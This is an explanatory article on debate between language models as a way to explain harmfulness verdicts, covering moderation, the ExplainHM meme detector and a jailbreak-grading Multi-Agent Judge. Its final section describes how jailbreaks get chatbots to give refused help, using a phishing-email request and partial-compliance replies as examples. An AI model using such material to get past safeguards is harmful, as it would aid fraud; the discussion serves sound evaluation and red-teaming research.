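# Debate between language models as a source of explanations for harmfulness judgements

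## What a harmfulness judgement is, and why models are made to argue about it

A harmfulness judgement is a decision on whether content breaks a rule against causing harm. The content may be a social media post, a chatbot's reply or a meme (an image with a caption, whose meaning usually depends on the two together). The rule is usually a company's own. In the first half of 2025, online platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the European Union on their terms and conditions rather than on the law, according to European Commission figures reported by the Spanish news agency EFE in *Ley de UE permitió que se revocasen 50 millones de bloqueos* (2026).

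Platforms long relied on classifiers, programs that read a text and return a label or a score. They are now turning to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models receive the written policy in their instructions and apply it to each item, as Chance and Chang describe in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of eight such systems. A language model can also write a *rationale*, a short text giving reasons for calling the item harmful or harmless. Some designers have one model argue that the item is harmful and another that it is harmless, let a judge decide, and present the arguments as the explanation of the verdict.

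### Who uses the verdicts

Human moderators review what automatic systems flag. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes their heavy caseloads and the complicated, changing policies they must apply. A moderator given only the label "hate speech" has to work out which group the post targets, which phrase does so, and which clause of the policy applies. An explanation can save some of that work, but only if it is specific. *Explainability and Hate Speech*, by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), reports experiments in which structured explanations cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%, though this is not evidence that their decisions were better. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

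People whose posts are removed also need reasons, because they cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users in the EU a right to those reasons. Article 17, as summarised by the online guide *All DSA Articles*, requires hosting companies to explain moderation decisions to the users they affect, and Article 20 requires platforms to run an appeals system. EFE reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of those. The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, since people tend to appeal when they think they have a case. The number of appeals may well grow. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces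 Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

Developers also use verdicts when they test a chatbot before release, to count how often they can provoke it into dangerous or abusive replies. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model instead. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews this practice and its weaknesses: a single model offers only one perspective, tends to favour long answers and answers phrased like its own, and can rank a nonsense reply highly if it is written in a persuasive style. A developer who sees only the label "harmful" cannot tell whether the grading model recognised a dangerous instruction or reacted to an alarming word.

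### Where the right answer comes from

Researchers test how well a system judges by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, the labels that human annotators gave to the same items. Usually several people label each item and the researchers merge their answers into one. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 datasets that take a simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators, eight that settle disputes in meetings and nine that discard the disputed items.

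People often disagree about whether a text is harmful. HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, has an agreement score of 46%, where zero is the level expected by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) classes this score as moderate. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but a good part of it does not. For the dataset *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered a series of questions about toxic comments and gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected slips and marked which of the others' answers they accepted as equally correct. When accepted answers were counted as agreement, the figure rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from annotators reading the comment differently. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*,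 Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026) make the strong general claim that the same utterance may be hateful, funny or acceptable depending on who interprets it.

Accuracy in this field therefore means how often a system's verdicts match the labels produced by a labelling procedure. Suppose two of three annotators call a post hateful and the third calls it only offensive. The reference label is "hateful", and a model that answers "offensive" is marked wrong, although one annotator agrees with it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) measured how this affects results on HateXplain. A model trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and about 58% of the posts where they disagreed. On a test set in which half the posts were disputed, that model would score about 69%. Discarding the disputed half would raise its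 score to about 80% without any change to the model.

Interpreting a model's accuracy also requires knowing the mix of labels. Chance and Chang tested models on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. Members of those communities labelled the posts. About 59% were labelled "reclaimed", so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be 59% accurate. Only two of the models beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the models' instructions.

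### One post, two readings

Suppose a model is asked whether this invented post in a town's Facebook group is harmful: "The new family at number 12 has discovered that bins exist. Only took them until March." The model might well answer no, and explain that the post is mild sarcasm about household rubbish, with no threat, slur or mention of any protected group. That reading is sensible, and if asked to think again, the model is likely to repeat it and add a reason or two.

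Researchers have observed this behaviour on other tasks. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) named it "degeneration of thought" and reported that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect yields no new ideas, even when the answer is wrong. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that on some reasoning tasks, a simple statistical probe can predict the final answer from a model's internal activity before the model writes the first word of its reasoning. Pushing the activity along the direction the probe found changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in other directions, which suggests that the early signal helps to cause the answer. Harmfulness judgements may work differently, but where they work the same way, the model writes its reasons after it has made the decision.

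In a debate, two models receive the post about the bins with opposite instructions. The model arguing for "harmless" repeats the reading above. The model arguing for "harmful" has to find a different reading, and it can point out that the post identifies a household to its neighbours and stresses that the family is new. If the family has recently come from abroad, and the group knows it, the joke draws on an old stereotype of foreigners as dirty and invites others to join in. Whoever decides can now ask who lives at number 12, a question that was missing from the single answer.

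The second reading may still be wrong. A model told to argue that a message is harmful will do so even for a birthday greeting, so the existence of an argument proves very little. The method depends on the judge being able to tell well-supported arguments from unsupported ones.

### Two practices called "multi-agent debate"

The phrase "multi-agent debate" covers two different procedures. In the older use, several copies of a model exchange answers until they agree. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had each copy answer a question on its own, then showed it the other copies' answers and asked for an updated response, and repeated this step. The copies have no assigned positions, and there is no judge. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy rose from 67% for a single model to about 82% on arithmetic problems,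 and from 77% to 85% on school mathematics. A majority vote among the copies without discussion gave 69% and 81%, respectively.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) later tested voting and discussion separately on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gain. They also proved, within a simplified mathematical model of the exchange, that discussion by itself does not change the expected correctness of the answers, because shifts towards and away from the right answer cancel on average. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were rather agreeable and nearly always converged. That suits arithmetic, where there is one right answer, but when human readers disagree about whether a post is harmful, convergence may hide the minority reading.

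In adversarial debate, language models called *debaters* argue for conflicting positions assigned to them, whatever answer each would give on its own. The *judge*, a model or a person, reads the arguments and gives the verdict. The *transcript* is the full text of the debate as the judge sees it. This design goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. In moderation, the roles are often those of a courtroom. Kath and colleagues, for example, describe a prosecutor, a defender and a judge.

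Debate procedures differ in important ways, including when the judge sees the arguments. In CourtEval, one of the systems Yu reviews for grading model outputs, the judge gives a score, reads a critic's attack and a defender's answer, and then revises the score, so the debate can only change an existing judgement. Other judges see the item and the arguments together. Papers also use the same name for different procedures. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* calls its method "multi-agent debate" too, but its agents argue "tit for tat" under a judge that manages the exchange.

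### Consultancy and the information gap

A judge may do better after reading a debate for reasons other than the opposition between the debaters. The debate also gives the judge several hundred words of analysis, and one model's analysis might have helped as much. Researchers test for this with *consultancy*, a comparison condition in which a single model argues one side to the judge and no other model replies. For the post about the bins, a consultant told to argue for "harmful" would describe only the stereotype, and the judge would have to think of the innocent reading unaided. When debate beats consultancy, the rebuttal is a likely cause. A comparison with a judge who reads only the item shows whether any of this text helps.

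Many experiments also create an *information gap*, in which the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. They might have the whole thread from the town's Facebook group while the judge has only the one post. The judge then depends on the debaters for facts, and a debater can mislead by leaving something out, unless its opponent supplies it. Without a gap, debaters can only point to things the judge could already see. Some moderation systems have this gap and others don't, and a benefit found under one condition may not carry over to the other.

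### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be good in two separate senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. (Some authors also use "faithful" for a text that stays true to its source material, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes; that is another matter.)

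A crude word filter gives faithful explanations. If it blocks every post that contains a word on its list and prints "blocked because of this word", the message is exactly true, even if the user thinks the rule is foolish. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. A classifier could flag the post about the bins because the word "family" happened to occur in many abusive posts in its training data. A second model, which sees the verdict but not the classifier's workings, could then write a thoughtful paragraph on stereotypes about immigrants. Readers would find it persuasive, but a user who appealed would be arguing against a reason that played no part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use a more serious case, a court that relies on a program's prediction of reoffending, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there.

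The paragraph on stereotypes is a *label-conditioned rationale*, which means that its writer, a model, was told in advance which verdict to justify. Such texts are routine in this field. For instance, the toxicity detection system *SMARTER* (2025) includes a prompt that collects explanations for a single given label. Every debater's argument is also label-conditioned by design. Because the debater was assigned its view, the argument can't be an account of how the debater reached it. The argument can still be part of a faithful explanation of the verdict if the judge ruled as it did because of that argument.

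Having models explain their own verdicts is not obviously better. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models whether texts were toxic and why, then asked whether their reasons were sufficient. The largest, Llama-70B, called its reasons sufficient more than 90% of the time. Llama-8B did so for about 40 to 60% of the texts, but added more reasons in at least 80% of cases. Ministral-8B called its reasons sufficient only three times in the entire experiment. These models are small by current standards, and consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a model can consistently endorse reasons that did not influence its verdict. However, the newer audit by Chance and Chang points the same way. When they added definitions to the instructions, the models used much more of the definitions' vocabulary in their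 rationales, whichever verdict they gave, and the justifications changed more than the decisions did.

Readers' ratings of explanations cannot establish whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people could see how the model decided, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Tests that avoid human ratings rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

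A system that offers a debate as its explanation has to be checked for both accuracy and faithfulness. The debate improves accuracy if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to the reference labels than the item alone or one side's case would. It is faithful if its arguments are the real reason for the verdict, and not if the judge would have ruled the same way without them. A debate can improve accuracy without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

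## Harmful memes: two opposed explanations and a trained judge

During the COVID-19 pandemic, anti-vaccination groups circulated a meme of Bill Gates carrying a vaccine gun, with a reference to the keys Ctrl, Alt and Delete. To explain why it is harmful, a person has to recognise Gates, know that vaccine opponents often target him, and know that the three keys restart a Windows computer. Lin, Luo and colleagues use this example in *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (2024) to argue that a moderation system should put such background, which the image does not supply, into words. Their system, ExplainHM, tries to get this background by having language models explain every meme in two opposite ways.

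ExplainHM is an early system of this kind. Its debaters were copies of either LLaVA-13B, an open model that accepts images and text, or GPT-3.5, the text-only model then behind ChatGPT. Both date from 2023 and current models read images far better, so ExplainHM's scores don't show what is possible now. But its design is simple enough to follow step by step, and Lin and colleagues published experiments in which they removed its parts one at a time.

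### One prompt, two labels

Lin and colleagues give each meme to two debaters. Each debater's prompt includes the words on the image and asks for a short explanation, using background knowledge, of "how the harmfulness of the meme is reasoned as" a particular label. The label is "harmless" for one debater and "harmful" for the other, and the prompts are otherwise identical. Every meme gets both prompts, whatever its reference label, so neither prompt indicates which label is correct.

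This produces two rationales, each written to support a given label and at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each debater writes once without seeing the other's text, so neither can point out mistakes in the other's argument. That kind of rebuttal is what distinguishes most debates from consultancy. Lin and colleagues list the single turn as a limitation and propose studying longer debates in future.

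The researchers assign each debater a label because a model asked an open question may give only a superficial reading. One meme pairs a picture of the crucifixion with the words "the original scarecrow". Asked directly whether it was harmful, LLaVA tended to call it harmless, a playful comparison between Jesus and a scarecrow. GPT-3.5, which had to defend the label "harmful" and so could not stop at that reading, wrote that the meme could offend people for whom the crucifixion is sacred.

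GPT-3.5 could not see images, so it worked from a description that LLaVA wrote. If that description was wrong, both debaters and the judge started from the same mistake. GPT-3.5 also had stricter instructions, which barred the debaters from relying on imagination or naming the label they were defending, and required the judge to disregard exaggerated arguments.

### Two judges

A model judge first assesses the arguments, using LLaVA, the same model as the debaters. It receives the meme, both rationales and the question whether the meme is harmless or harmful. Lin and colleagues kept the same model so that the judge would not introduce biases of its own. The drawback is that any detail LLaVA cannot detect is missing from every stage up to this point.

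The model judge has had no training on this task, and Lin and colleagues thought its answers too unreliable to use alone. They therefore trained a second, much smaller judge based on Flan-T5, a language model that they could train on a single graphics card. For each meme, its text input is

T̂ = [T, r⁽¹⁾, r⁽²⁾]

where T is the text on the meme, r⁽¹⁾ is the rationale that the model judge preferred, r⁽²⁾ is the other rationale, and the brackets mean that the three pieces follow one another as a single text. If the model judge answered "harmful", the trained judge reads the case for "harmful" first. The order thus passes on the model judge's verdict without stating it. Lin and colleagues hoped that the trained judge would use this hint to concentrate on the memes that the model judge got wrong and learn to correct it.

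The trained judge also receives the image. A separate image model, CLIP, divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. As the judge processes the text, it adds a weighted mixture of these lists to each token, having learned during training which patches matter for which tokens. It then labels the meme "harmful" or "harmless".

Training adjusts the judge to make the following loss as small as possible:

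L = CE(f(I, T̂), y)

Here I is the image, f(I, T̂) is the judge's prediction, y is the reference label, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the reference label. If the annotators labelled a meme harmful and the judge gave "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. With a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61.

ExplainHM then shows users whichever of the two rationales was written to support the trained judge's verdict. The loss depends only on the label, so training never rewards the judge for choosing a rationale that is true, or for relying on the one that users will read.

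### The golfing meme

One error that Lin and colleagues discuss involves a meme with the text "Going golfing & ignoring pandemic". The picture is the "distracted boyfriend" stock photograph, in which a man out with his girlfriend turns to look at another woman. Someone has covered parts of it with Donald Trump's face and an American flag. The meme is presumably a joke about a president who neglects his country to play golf. Its reference label is "harmful".

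The debater arguing for "harmless" recognised the format but misread the picture. It described a man in a red hat, possibly resembling Trump, who would rather watch golf on television than listen to his girlfriend, and it called this a light-hearted view of relationships. Lin and colleagues attribute the red hat to the woman in the photograph, who wears red and whose face is unclear in the low-quality image. The debater's explanation also omits the pandemic, the subject of half the text.

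The debater assigned "harmful" did bring up the pandemic. It argued that the people in the picture were enjoying themselves instead of taking COVID-19 seriously, and that such humour is insensitive to those who have suffered from the disease or lost relatives. But it did not identify Trump or the flag either, so it missed the criticism of a government. Lin and colleagues call its argument rather far-fetched.

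The trained judge answered "harmless", which counts as an error, and the accompanying explanation was the story about television. A moderator who read only that explanation would have no reason to think of the pandemic. In a second turn, the opposing debater could have asked why a joke about relationships would mention a pandemic.

The reference label is open to question because Lin and colleagues define harm broadly, as anything that could hurt a person, an organisation, a community or society. Satire of a politician can meet that definition, but many people would call it legitimate comment.

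Another of their errors shows that a debater assigned a position may not argue for it. The meme shows a boy eating cotton candy, with the text "you mean i don't have to pick it?!?" The annotators labelled it harmful, evidently because it alludes to the enslaved Black people who picked cotton in America. Neither debater made the connection. The debater told to argue for "harmful" wrote that the meme was fun and that nobody could reasonably call it harmful, so the judge received two arguments for "harmless" and classified the meme that way. If the judge had correctly chosen "harmful", ExplainHM would have displayed that verdict with a text explaining that the meme was harmless.

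Lin and colleagues observed something similar with a few memes that annotators had labelled "harmful" by mistake or on debatable grounds. The debater defending that label tended to write vague sentences with no clear reasoning. Lin and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, since a poor case for a wrong label should be easy to reject. The cotton candy meme gives some reason for caution, because a weak argument may mean that there is no good case for the label or that the debater has missed the point, and a judge reading the argument may not be able to tell which.

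Even when the debater on the correct side does write an argument, its reasons can be wrong. One meme shows a woman and calls her a "sandwich maker" that "doubles as an ironing board". The insult is that women are household appliances, but the debater arguing for "harmful" interpreted the meme as a joke about domestic violence. A verdict of "harmful" would have matched the reference label, but the user would have received an explanation of a different offence.

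### Results on three datasets

Lin and colleagues tested ExplainHM on three public collections of memes: Harm-C, about COVID-19 (about 3,000 training memes and 354 test memes); Harm-P, about US politics (about 3,000 and 355); and FHM, Facebook's Hateful Memes collection (about 8,500 and 500). Annotators of Harm-C and Harm-P had distinguished "very harmful" from "partially harmful" memes, but Lin and colleagues merged the two labels, as earlier researchers had done.

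Accuracy alone can mislead on Harm-C, where 230 of the 354 test memes are harmless. A program that always answered "harmless" would be about 65% accurate. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1. To calculate it, one first takes each label separately and finds its precision (the share of the system's "harmful" answers that are right, for example) and its recall (the share of the harmful memes that the system finds). F1 combines the two:

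F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "harmful" and "harmless", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "harmless" would have an F1 of about 79% for that label and zero for "harmful", which gives a macro-F1 of about 39%.

ExplainHM's accuracy was 87.0% on Harm-C, 90.7% on Harm-P and 75.6% on FHM. Its macro-F1 scores were nearly the same, at 86.4%, 90.7% and 75.4%. The best earlier systems in the comparison were less accurate by 2.0, 0.9 and 0.7 points. The gap on FHM corresponds to about three memes. ExplainHM's lead in macro-F1 was larger, between 2.5 and 3.7 points, which means that its errors were more evenly divided between the two labels than those of the earlier systems.

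The debate accounts for only part of that lead. When Lin and colleagues trained the same small judge on the memes without any rationales, it scored a macro-F1 of 73.4% on FHM. The best earlier system, Pro-Cap, which uses machine-written descriptions of the image, scored 71.7%. Nearly half of ExplainHM's advantage over Pro-Cap on this dataset was therefore present without the debate.

### What the debate adds to accuracy

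Lin and colleagues trained and tested several reduced versions of the judge. These experiments, called ablations, show how much a system depends on each of its parts. The table gives the trained judge's accuracy, in per cent, for each set of inputs.

| Input to the trained judge | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meme only | 83.33 | 88.17 | 73.60 |
| Meme and the "harmful" rationale | 82.20 | 89.06 | 70.60 |
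| Meme and the "harmless" rationale | 85.31 | 88.75 | 72.60 |
| Meme and the rationale the model judge preferred | 85.59 | 89.38 | 73.40 |
| Meme and both rationales, "harmless" always first | 85.59 | 88.44 | 71.40 |
| Meme and both rationales, "harmful" always first | 85.03 | 90.17 | 71.00 |
| Meme and both rationales, preferred one first (full system) | 87.00 | 90.73 | 75.60 |

Removing the debate from the full system lowers its score by 3.67 points on Harm-C, 2.56 on Harm-P and 2.00 on FHM. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the rationales give the judge something it cannot find in the meme.

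The results on FHM complicate that reading. The judge scored 71.40% with both rationales in a fixed order, lower than the 73.60% it scored with none. Neither rationale helped on its own. On this dataset, the rationales improved accuracy only when their order also indicated the model judge's verdict.

It is hard to see why the model judge's verdict should make a difference of four points. Alone, the model judge was right on 57% of the FHM memes, and guessing would be right on 50%, because the test set contains 250 memes of each kind. Perhaps the trained judge learned when to overrule it, as Lin and colleagues suggest. They could have checked by training a judge on only the meme and the model judge's one-word verdict, but they do not report such an experiment. It therefore remains unclear how much the rationales and the verdict each contributed.

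The table also gives evidence on whether a second side helps. Lin and colleagues point out that dropping either debater from the full system lowers accuracy. But dropping a debater also removes the ordering, so the fairer comparison is with both rationales in a fixed order. Compared with the version that puts "harmless" first, the "harmless" rationale alone was 0.3 points worse on Harm-C, 0.3 points better on Harm-P and 1.2 points better on FHM. Another pair of rows gives stronger support for including both sides. Adding the losing rationale after the preferred one gained 1.4 points on both Harm-C and Harm-P and 2.2 on FHM, although this also shows the trained judge an order, which is a clearer sign of the model judge's choice.

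Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 test memes and an accuracy near 75%, each score has a standard error of about two points from the selection of test memes alone, though a comparison of two judges on the same memes can be somewhat more precise. On Harm-P, swapping the order of the two rationales changed accuracy by 1.7 points, which Lin and colleagues describe as not much of an effect. They say they averaged their results over ten runs, which would reduce chance variation from training. Yet all the accuracies they give for their own system on FHM correspond to a whole number of memes out of 500, which is always true of a single run but seldom true of an average of ten.

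The debate helped the untrained judge more. LLaVA, asked directly whether memes were harmful, was right about half the time on each dataset. After it read both rationales, its accuracy rose by six to eight points, to 58.19% on Harm-C, 56.11% on Harm-P and 57.00% on FHM. For GPT-3.5, the debate raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Harm-P and 5.8 on FHM but lowered it from 70.06% to 68.08% on Harm-C. Macro-F1 rose in all six comparisons.

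These judges still performed poorly. LLaVA's accuracy on Harm-C was 58.19%, below the 65% it would have got by always answering "harmless", though its macro-F1 of 56% was well above the 39% for that constant answer. The small judge that was trained on labelled memes and given no rationales outperformed every untrained judge by more than ten points. Human labels contributed far more to ExplainHM's accuracy than the debate did.

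### Ratings of the explanations

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 and ten professional linguistic annotators rate the quality of the explanations for harmful memes from FHM. GPT-4 rated explanations for 3,000 memes, and the annotators rated explanations for 50. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on informativeness, readability, soundness, conciseness and persuasiveness. For comparison, they also scored explanations that people had written for the same memes in an earlier study.

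| Average rating by the ten annotators | Informativeness | Readability | Soundness | Conciseness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 4.05 | 3.99 | 3.81 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 3.97 | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Human writers | 2.64 | 3.96 | 2.94 | 4.30 | 2.78 |

The models' advantage is partly due to length. The human explanations averaged about 14 words, LLaVA's about 125 and GPT-3.5's about 181. A single short sentence can give little information, and its writer may not have been trying to persuade anyone.

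GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's explanations much higher than the annotators did, giving them 4.82 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.03 for LLaVA's. Lin and colleagues suspect that it is biased towards the style of a related model. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 could not see the memes. Its API accepted only text at the time, so the researchers gave it LLaVA's description of each picture. If LLaVA had misread a picture, GPT-4 could not detect the error, and an explanation based on the same mistake would have looked sound. The prompt also stated that the meme was harmful.

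Every meme in both exercises was harmful, so the ratings do not measure the quality of the explanation a user receives when the system wrongly removes a harmless meme, which is when the user most needs a good one. Lin and colleagues give an example of such an error. The image shows a bearded man, and the text thanks a country for letting him in and then demands that it change to suit his beliefs. The reference label is "harmless", which some readers would dispute. ExplainHM answered "harmful" and displayed a fluent rationale about stereotypes and intolerance. Lin and colleagues suspect that the judge had learned to associate Muslims with harmful content because so many harmful memes in its training data target them, in which case the rationale did not give the real reason for the answer.

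Like any readers' ratings, these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they explain the decision through the rationales and do not explain how the judge works internally. In their ablations on Harm-C, the full system was right on 87.00% of the memes and the judge without rationales on 83.33%, so both were right on at least 70% of them. A judge could therefore reach the correct verdict on those memes without the debaters' arguments, though the full system's judge may still have relied on them. Researchers have tested this kind of faithfulness more directly in fact-checking.

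### Do the two rationales help people?

Lin and colleagues also gave the rationales to human judges. Ten English-speaking evaluators looked at 100 memes from the three datasets, half of them harmful, and decided which were harmful. They were right 58.50% of the time without the rationales, and 77.52% of the time when they saw the same memes again with both rationales. This 19-point gain is by far the largest effect of debate in the paper.

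The design cannot show how much of that gain came from the rationales, because the evaluators saw every meme twice and some would probably have understood a few more on a second look. The study had no control group that saw the memes twice without rationales to measure this effect. A gain of 19 points from a second look alone seems unlikely, so the rationales probably helped.

It is less clear that the two explanations helped because they were opposed. The study had no consultancy condition, in which evaluators would have read only one side's case, and no condition with neutral background information. For the meme about Bill Gates, a note identifying him and explaining the three keys might have been enough. LLaVA's rationales contain a lot of this kind of information, whichever side they support.

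The evaluators may also have learned from the rationales what the annotators counted as harmful. Someone who thinks that only threats and slurs are harmful will call the golfing meme harmless. After reading several dozen rationales about insensitivity and disrespect, the same person may apply a broader standard, closer to the annotators' own. Their accuracy would rise even if they understood the memes no better than before. The evaluators' initial accuracy was 58.50%, only a little above chance, which suggests that they and the annotators did not start with the same standard.

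For comparison, the small judge that was given no rationales scored between 73.60% and 88.17% on the full test sets. The evaluators, who had read both sides, do not seem to have done better, though they judged only a small sample of memes, which may have been easier or harder than average.

### Adding retrieved memes

LLaVA misread the golfing meme and missed the point of the cotton candy meme, and a second copy of LLaVA could not correct either error. *EXPLAINHM++* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a team that included several of ExplainHM's designers, calls the original form of debate "vulnerable" because it depends so heavily on the models' own ability to understand the meme. Memes are often noisy, and they keep changing, so a model may encounter a joke that did not exist when it was trained.

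Their new version, ExplainHM++, retrieves other memes from a collection and adds them to the debate to strengthen and refine the explanations. For the golfing meme, another "distracted boyfriend" with a politician's face on it could have shown the debaters that the picture was about politics. Lin and colleagues report that the system outperforms earlier methods on three public datasets and gives better explanations.

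Any gain in accuracy from ExplainHM++ may come from retrieval rather than debate. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, used retrieval without debate. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on FHM and tested it on the COVID-19 memes of Harm-C, which they call HarMeme. Accuracy was 60.3% when the model predicted the label itself, and 81.7% when they instead took a vote over the labels of the most similar memes in the COVID-19 collection. Showing that ExplainHM++ benefits from debate would require comparing it with a single model that receives the same retrieved memes.

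### Detectors that use no debate

Mei and colleagues train their model in two stages. They first train it to give the correct label. Then they freeze it and train a small additional part, which represents each meme as a point in a numerical space. This second stage moves memes with the same label closer together and pushes apart memes that look similar but have opposite labels. It suits memes because people often turn a harmless picture into an insult by changing the caption.

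When trained and tested on each dataset separately, the model reached 91.6% on Harm-P, where Mei and colleagues list ExplainHM at 90.7%. It reached 88.1% on the COVID-19 memes, where ExplainHM's designers reported 87.0%, and 82.1% on FHM. With ordinary training, Qwen2-VL-7B reached only 85.9% on Harm-P, well below ExplainHM. The comparison shows that a good training method can match or exceed the accuracy of this debate system without using a debater. It does not show that ExplainHM would be as good without its debate, because the gaps on Harm-P and the COVID-19 memes amount to only three or four memes each, and Qwen2-VL-7B is newer and much larger than the Flan-T5 judge.

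Detectors can also give reasons without a debate. The published version of the same work, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), reports that the method also yields better rationales than ordinary training. *MemeIntel* (2025) trains models on memes paired with explanations, so that a single model produces both the label and the reason. It reports an improvement of about seven points over the previous best result on FHM. *Learning from Mistakes* (2025) retrieves descriptions of how models misjudged similar memes and adds them to the prompt, so that a single model can avoid the same errors. This targets failures like the one on the golfing meme without a debate.

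A system can also collect different readings of a meme without assigning a verdict to each. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SGoT-R1*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash play social media users from ten occupational groups and interpret each meme in character. They grouped similar interpretations and trained Qwen2-VL-7B to write out the groups before giving a label. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 84.5% on FHM this way, compared with 78.6% with ordinary training. The simulated users could agree or disagree, so none had to argue that an obviously innocent meme was harmful, as one debater always must in ExplainHM.

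Wang and colleagues list ExplainHM's 75.6% on FHM next to their own result, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because ExplainHM's test set had 500 memes and theirs had 1,000. They also list Mr.Harm, a 2023 system by some of ExplainHM's designers that learned from a single model's reasoning about each meme. Mr.Harm scored 75.4% on FHM, 86.2% on Harm-C and 89.6% on Harm-P. ExplainHM, which uses two opposed explanations, scored 0.2, 0.8 and 1.1 points higher.

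## Jailbreak replies: a critic, a defender and a judge

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot gives help its developer trained it to refuse. When developers test a model with such requests, someone has to decide whether each reply gives harmful help. These requests are harmful by design, so the judgement concerns only the reply.

Suppose the request is for an email that would trick bank customers into revealing their passwords. A bare "I can't help with that" is harmless and a convincing email is harmful, but other replies are harder to judge. One might apologise, warn against fraud and then supply the email. Another might open with "Sure, here is your email" but then give advice on choosing a strong password. A program that looks for words of refusal would get both wrong. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *JAILJUDGE*, tested such a program on several collections of replies.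 It was right on 72% of their main test set but only 19% of a set in ten languages, presumably because it looked for English phrases.

A reply can also stay on topic without being useful to a criminal. *JailMeter* (2026) defines a jailbreak as successful only if the reply serves the malicious purpose and answers the request completely. It also compares eight published evaluation methods on one set of replies and reports large differences between the methods.

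A debate could help here because one side can quote the sentence that would help a fraudster, and the other can point out what the reply leaves out. In November 2025, researchers proposed a system along these lines, the Multi-Agent Judge, which they revised in 2026. They tested it on HAJailBench, a collection of replies they had labelled themselves.

### How the Multi-Agent Judge works

The system has three main roles: a critic who argues that the reply is unsafe, a defender who answers the critic, and a judge. The same language model can play all three. In the strongest version, that model is Qwen3-14B, an open model far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

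Before any debate, the system removes the easy cases. It gives every reply of fewer than 20 characters the safest score, and it passes short replies that contain words such as "sorry" or "cannot". A model then checks the remaining replies for refusals. These rules save money because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't need a debate. They could miss a harmful answer to a yes-or-no question, but such answers are probably rare.

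Next, the system selects five aspects of safety for the debaters to discuss, to keep them on the subject. Choosing aspects for each case, instead of using a fixed checklist, makes it possible to leave out irrelevant criteria. *SceneJailEval*, a paper on evaluating jailbreaks, gives the example of truthfulness, which is in some checklists but is irrelevant to hate speech. The designers of the Multi-Agent Judge concede that the debaters may overlook a new kind of harm if it falls outside the five aspects.

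The system also deletes passages in the reply that closely match the request, because chatbots often repeat the user's words and a judge might mistake the user's harmful words for the chatbot's. Optionally, a model then marks other irrelevant text for deletion. But if a user supplied a draft of the fraudulent email and the chatbot returned it with small improvements, deleting the matching passages could remove most of the evidence.

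The critic and the defender then argue for up to three rounds, so they can answer each other, unlike the debaters in ExplainHM, the meme system. For example, the defender can object that the email the critic called convincing names no bank and contains no link, and the critic can reply that a fraudster could add both in a minute. The judge reads both the objection and the reply.

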